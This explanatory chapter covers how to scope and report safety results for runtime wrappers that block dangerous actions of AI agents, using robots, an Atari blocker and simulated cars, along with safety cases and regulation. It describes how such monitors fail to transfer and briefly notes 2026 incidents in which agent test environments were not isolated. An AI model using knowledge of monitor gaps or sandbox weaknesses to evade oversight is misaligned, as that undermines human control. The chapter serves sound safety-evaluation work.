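A held-out environment stops being held out once engineers use its results to change the wrapper. If the wrapper fails in a new warehouse and they lower its threshold until it passes, the pass shows only that some threshold works there. They can keep the new threshold, but they need to test it in warehouses they haven't used before.

Choosing the best of several wrappers has the same effect. Suppose a wrapper fails in 30% of warehouses. The chance that it passes in 10 random ones is

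0.7^10 ≈ 2.8%

If the company tries 20 equally bad wrappers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes everywhere is

1 − (1 − 0.028)^20 ≈ 44%

For 10 clean warehouses, the formula gives an upper bound of 26%, which is below the true rate of 30%. The company would therefore report too low a bound 44% of the time, although the formula is supposed to limit that chance to 5%. Real candidates tend to fail in the same places, which would reduce the bias but not remove it. The usual remedy is to choose among candidates in one group of environments and test only the winner in another.

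Leaving out failures can be worse. If a company tests 12 warehouses and reports only the 5 where the wrapper worked, a reader who applies the formula will get an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, even though the wrapper failed in 7 of 12, or 58%. Publishing the list of test environments before the first run makes such omissions visible. The list should include environments where the wrapper crashed or couldn't read its input, since those are failures to transfer too.

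An average score can hide failures even when it includes every environment. *SafeCoEvo* gives separate results for two groups of unseen scenarios. Its guardrails transferred well to security scenarios, which involve an attacker, but gained much less on safety scenarios. A static version did best overall in the safety group, so the continual adaptation that helped against attackers brought no clear benefit there. A company mainly concerned with accidents could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a combined score.

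## Stating the scope of a safety result

A company can test its wrapper carefully and still mislead people by publishing only "the wrapper is safe in new warehouses". An engineer elsewhere can't tell from this whether her warehouse resembles the ones tested. A scope statement lets her check by naming the environments, agents, hazards and assumptions for which the testers showed the result.

### What a reader needs

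The table gives a scope statement for the delivery-robot wrapper, with invented details.

| Item | Delivery-robot wrapper |
|---|---|
| Environments and versions | Five European warehouses with dry concrete floors; robot software 4.2 |
| Agents | One route planner, version 7, which no longer learns |
| Definition of danger | Contact with a person or a forklift; damaged goods don't count |
| Input | Distances from a laser rangefinder and the robot's speed, ten times a second |
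| Assumed dynamics | Braking at 2 m/s² or better, with loads of up to 50 kg |
| Fallback action | Brake to a halt |
| Amount of testing | 2,000 episodes in each warehouse; three collisions, all in the same one |
| Tuning history | Engineers chose the threshold in two other warehouses, then froze it |
| Errors | Missed 3% of dangerous actions and blocked 8% of harmless ones |
| Not tested | Ramps, wet floors, loading docks, other makes of robot |

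Suppose the engineer's floors are also dry concrete, but her robots carry 80 kg. She can see that the braking figure may not hold at that load and measure it before she installs anything, whereas the short claim would have given her no reason to check.

Version numbers matter because a software update can change the wrapper's input, and the tuning history shows whether the test warehouses were held out.

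The last row can't list every untested condition. It is most useful when it lists the ones a reader might reasonably assume the test covered, such as wet floors and loading docks, which are common in warehouses.

### The operational design domain

Carmakers already have a formal way to describe where a system should work, called its operational design domain. SAE, an engineering society, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", as quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). In an example from ASAM's concept paper on these domains, a slow shuttle's domain might be urban areas with fixed routes, pedestrians and cyclists. A motorway system's domain might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

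Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, traces the limits of a domain to what the vehicle can perceive and what it can do. Low sun can blind a camera, for example, and ice lengthens the stopping distance. The developer then has to show that the vehicle

- drives safely while the conditions hold
- detects when they no longer hold
- reaches a safe state when that happens, for instance by handing control to a human driver.

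Most of the wrapper studies described so far test only the equivalent of the first requirement. For the delivery robots, meeting the second would require a way to detect a wet floor, such as a monitor that compares actual braking with the braking the model predicts. Meeting the third would require a fallback that still works on a wet floor.

Several organisations have published checklists of conditions to consider. One that Hawkins cites includes rare events that still belong to the domain, such as toll booths and police stops. A payments assistant would need a similar list that includes refunds and foreign currencies. But Hawkins says that none of the published checklists is guaranteed to be complete, and that a very detailed description becomes too large to use. He suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail where it turns out to affect the vehicle.

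An operational design domain is also only part of a scope statement. It describes the surroundings, but not how much testing took place, which version of the agent drove, or what counted as an accident. Engineers can write one before running any tests, because it records where they intend the system to work. According to the standard *Road Vehicles*, the domain of a car with the highest level of automation is unlimited. Giving a wrapper an unlimited domain would mean making a claim about every environment, which no finite set of tests could establish.

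### External validity

Experimental scientists ask how far a result extends beyond the experiment that produced it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity. A result is internally valid if the treatment caused the observed difference, and externally valid if the same effect would appear with other subjects, settings, versions of the treatment and ways of measuring the outcome.

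For a wrapper, the subjects are agents, the settings are environments, and the measure depends on the definition of danger. Running the same agent with and without the wrapper helps establish internal validity but provides no evidence about a different agent or building.

Pham and colleagues are unusually precise about which differences their tests cover. They describe each guardrail input along six dimensions: whose behaviour the guardrail judges, how the interaction runs, which agents take part, how much context the guardrail sees, whether it receives a policy, and how the log is formatted. An input counts as "unseen" if it differs from the training data on at least one of these. ATBench is unseen in its log format, and the other two benchmarks are unseen in their policies. Readers can therefore tell what kind of novelty each score measures, which they could not learn from the word "generalises"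 alone.

The concept of external validity doesn't include a procedure for checking whether a result holds in other settings. Any author can add "external validity may be limited" to any paper, and the sentence will be true but almost useless. A more useful statement names a specific difference between settings and explains why it might change the result. For the delivery robots, that might be "we expect more collisions on ramps, because the braking model assumes a level floor".

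### Two claims rewritten

"The Blocker transfers perfectly" comes from a section heading in the Atari paper by Saunders and colleagues. The heading doesn't identify what the Blocker transferred between, although the text beneath it does. A version with its scope included might read:

> In OpenAI Gym's version of the Atari game Pong, a Blocker trained on human oversight of one agent also stopped every catastrophe that other agents attempted. Those agents had different network designs or settings, a different learning algorithm, or earlier training that rewarded the catastrophe, and they still mastered the game. The researchers defined only one catastrophe, the paddle entering a strip at the bottom of the screen. The Blocker took the screen and the proposed action as input, and replaced blocked actions with "up". The trials did not cover other games, layouts or dynamics.

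The input row also helps explain the result. The Blocker had its own colour image of the game, 105 by 80 pixels, while the main type of agent saw a 42-by-42 grey one, so changing the agent didn't change the Blocker's input. Two rows remain empty because the account of these trials gives neither the number of episodes per agent nor the rate of needless blocks. The agents still mastered Pong, which suggests that needless blocks didn't severely hinder them, but doesn't show how common those blocks were.

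The second claim comes from Corsi and colleagues, who conclude from their robot trials that "the verified safety interface transfers to hardware". Their paper contains most of what a fuller version needs:

A Hello Robot Stretch 2 had no collisions in 18 real indoor episodes using a safety module and shield developed in simulation, without retraining or new verification. With the shield off, it collided in 27.8% of episodes. It reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes with or without the shield. The safety module reads 11 distances from a laser rangefinder that scans the half-circle ahead, and the safety guarantee assumes that this sensor is properly calibrated. The hardware trials did not cover other robots, outdoor settings or badly calibrated sensors.

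"Verified" also needs explaining, because the verification program certified 77.1% of the safety module's possible inputs for the version on the physical robot. The shield covered the rest and was active in 7.8% of steps. To keep the calculation manageable, Corsi and colleagues accepted 97.6% confidence in the certificate, compared with 99.99% in the main simulations.

The condition about calibration matters because a module can obey its certified rule and still let the robot get too close to an obstacle. Suppose the module must not drive forward when an obstacle is within 0.3 metres, and the rangefinder reads 0.1 metres too long (both figures are invented). At a true distance of 0.25 metres, the reading is 0.35 metres, so the module may drive forward even though the robot is already closer to the obstacle than its designers allowed.

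### A limitations passage and its gaps

Many papers have a section on limitations, which is the natural place for much of this information. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, presents a wrapper for simulated cars in changing traffic. Each episode has a budget for "cost", which rises when the car gets too close to other vehicles or, on a racetrack, to the edge of the road. The highest cost the wrapper allows for the next action is

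τ = g × (remaining budget) / (remaining steps)

where g is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car has spent 8 after 60 steps, the limit is 2/40 = 0.05, and dense traffic with g = 0.5 would halve it to 0.025. If the agent proposes an action that would exceed the limit, the wrapper sends one with a lower predicted risk.

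Tomashevskiy tested the wrapper on merging, motorway driving, junctions and a racetrack, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate fell 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

The paper lists specific limitations: the tests used only simulated driving, short training and a limited number of random seeds (separate runs with different random numbers), and the wrapper judges traffic by simple measures of density and change. It also states that collision rates in a simulator cannot replace validation in a real vehicle.

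The passage also states the theory's assumption that a permissible fallback action always exists, so an engineer can check whether it holds. Once the budget has run out, the limit is zero or below, and a car hemmed in by traffic may have no permissible action left.

Several things that would matter to someone reusing the wrapper are missing from the passage:

- **Needless blocks.** The paper's tables give collisions, proximity risk and minimum distance, but not how often the wrapper intervened or how much reward the agent earned. A car that never dared to merge could also have a low collision rate. The paper proves a limit on the lost reward that depends on how often the wrapper intervenes, but without that frequency a reader can't calculate it.
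- **Local work.** An appendix explains that each driving task had its own code for measuring danger, reading the traffic and choosing the fallback. The results therefore show one method working in four places after local adaptation, and not a finished wrapper moving between them.
- **The comparison.** Tomashevskiy argues that fixed safety margins are brittle, but compares the wrapper only with an agent that has none. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from adapting the margin.
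- **The weakest result.** In merging traffic with the most change, the collision rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198, a reduction of 22%. The unprotected agent also collided less there than in unchanging traffic, where its rate was 0.1000, so "high" change did not mean a harder test.

A reader who saw only the 91.6% figure and the limitations passage would probably expect too much from the wrapper in a new environment, although nothing above makes the figure itself wrong.

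### Whether narrow claims make research look useless

Researchers understandably object that narrow claims make their results look unimportant. "Works with several agents in one Atari game" sounds trivial next to "transfers perfectly", and reviewers, funders and customers may pass over the careful paper for a bolder one. A claim can also be too narrow to be useful. A claim about exactly 18 episodes on one robot only records what happened, and researchers run experiments to learn about more than the episodes they ran.

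However, other people can build on a narrow claim if it is true. An engineer who reads the rewritten Pong claim learns that she may be able to replace her agent without collecting new labels if the environment stays the same. She also learns which experiment to run next, such as moving the forbidden strip. Someone who relies on the broad version and takes the Blocker to another game will learn only when it fails that "perfectly" referred only to agents.

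A bold heading probably does attract more readers, so the reply doesn't fully answer the worry about attention. But the heading doesn't have to become long or dull. "The Blocker transfers between agents in Pong" is only three words longer than the original and removes the main ambiguity.

Authors can also say what they expect beyond their tests, as long as they keep expectations separate from results. Corsi and colleagues, for example, could predict that their shield will also work in other rooms. This prediction would be more useful than silence or a claim of proof, because another laboratory could test it.

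A developer could misuse narrow claims by removing conditions from the claim's scope after each failure until it covers only the cases that went well. Publishing the planned scope and the list of test environments before testing prevents this.

### Safety cases

A company deciding whether to switch on its robots needs more than a list of narrow results. It has to argue from them to a conclusion about a particular workplace. Engineers in safety-critical industries write this argument down as a *safety case*, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions on which the reasoning depends. A much shortened one for a single warehouse might be:

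- Claim: a robot with this wrapper will hit a person on fewer than 1 in 100,000 trips.
- Argument: the wrapper brakes while the robot still has room to stop.
- Evidence: braking tests, sensor checks and 2,000 test trips without a collision.
- Assumptions: the floor is dry, loads stay below 50 kg, and nobody steps out from behind a shelf within the stopping distance.

Setting the argument out this way shows that the test trips support a far weaker claim than the one the company makes. By the formula for clean runs, 2,000 trips give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/2,000, or 1 in 670. The company must find other evidence, run many more trips or make a weaker claim. The last assumption also looks doubtful in any warehouse where people work between the shelves.

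Regulators now apply this approach to AI that drives cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) analyzes the earlier draft, under which the safety case must show that the manufacturer has defined its safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope.

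The adopted rules also cover the simulator. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and that manufacturers have to combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. Research on wrappers would benefit from the same practice, because a result from a simulator that leaves out wheel slip can't support a claim about slippery floors.

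The developer normally writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so the developer may collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. The argument can also be logical but rest on a false assumption. In 2026, incidents during AI agent testing showed that test environments assumed to be isolated from real systems were not. Stating in a safety case that the test environment is isolated makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to test it by trying to break out.

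Outside checks address some of this. The UN rules require audited safety management, recorded driving data and continuous monitoring once the cars are on the road. According to Sidley, the draft also required manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to refine the list of hazards.

### When to reopen a claim

Hawkins recommends reviewing the operational design domain throughout a system's life. A wrapper's scope statement helps identify which changes call for a new test and where to begin.

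| Change | What to recheck first |
|---|---|
| A new version of the simulator, a tool or the robot's software | Whether the wrapper still reads its input correctly |
| A new agent, or more training for the old one | Missed dangers and needless blocks on the actions it now proposes |
| A moved or replaced sensor | Readings against known distances |
| New tyres, heavier loads or a different floor | Stopping distance |
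| A new hazard, such as a loading dock | The definition of danger and the fallback action |
| A new threshold | Both error rates, in environments that played no part in choosing it |
| An accident, a near miss or a sudden rise in blocks | The assumption that failed, and every other claim that depends on it |

Not every change requires repeating all the tests. If the company replaces a rangefinder with an identical one, a calibration check may be enough. If it buys one with a shorter range, the robot will detect obstacles later, and the company has to redo the argument that the robot can stop in time.

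An outside payment service can rename a field without notice, and a warehouse manager may not think to mention a new floor coating. A company can catch many such changes by replaying a fixed set of known dangerous and harmless cases through the live connection every day, without carrying out the actions. To detect a change in the floor, it can compare the robots' routine stops with the braking figure in the scope statement.
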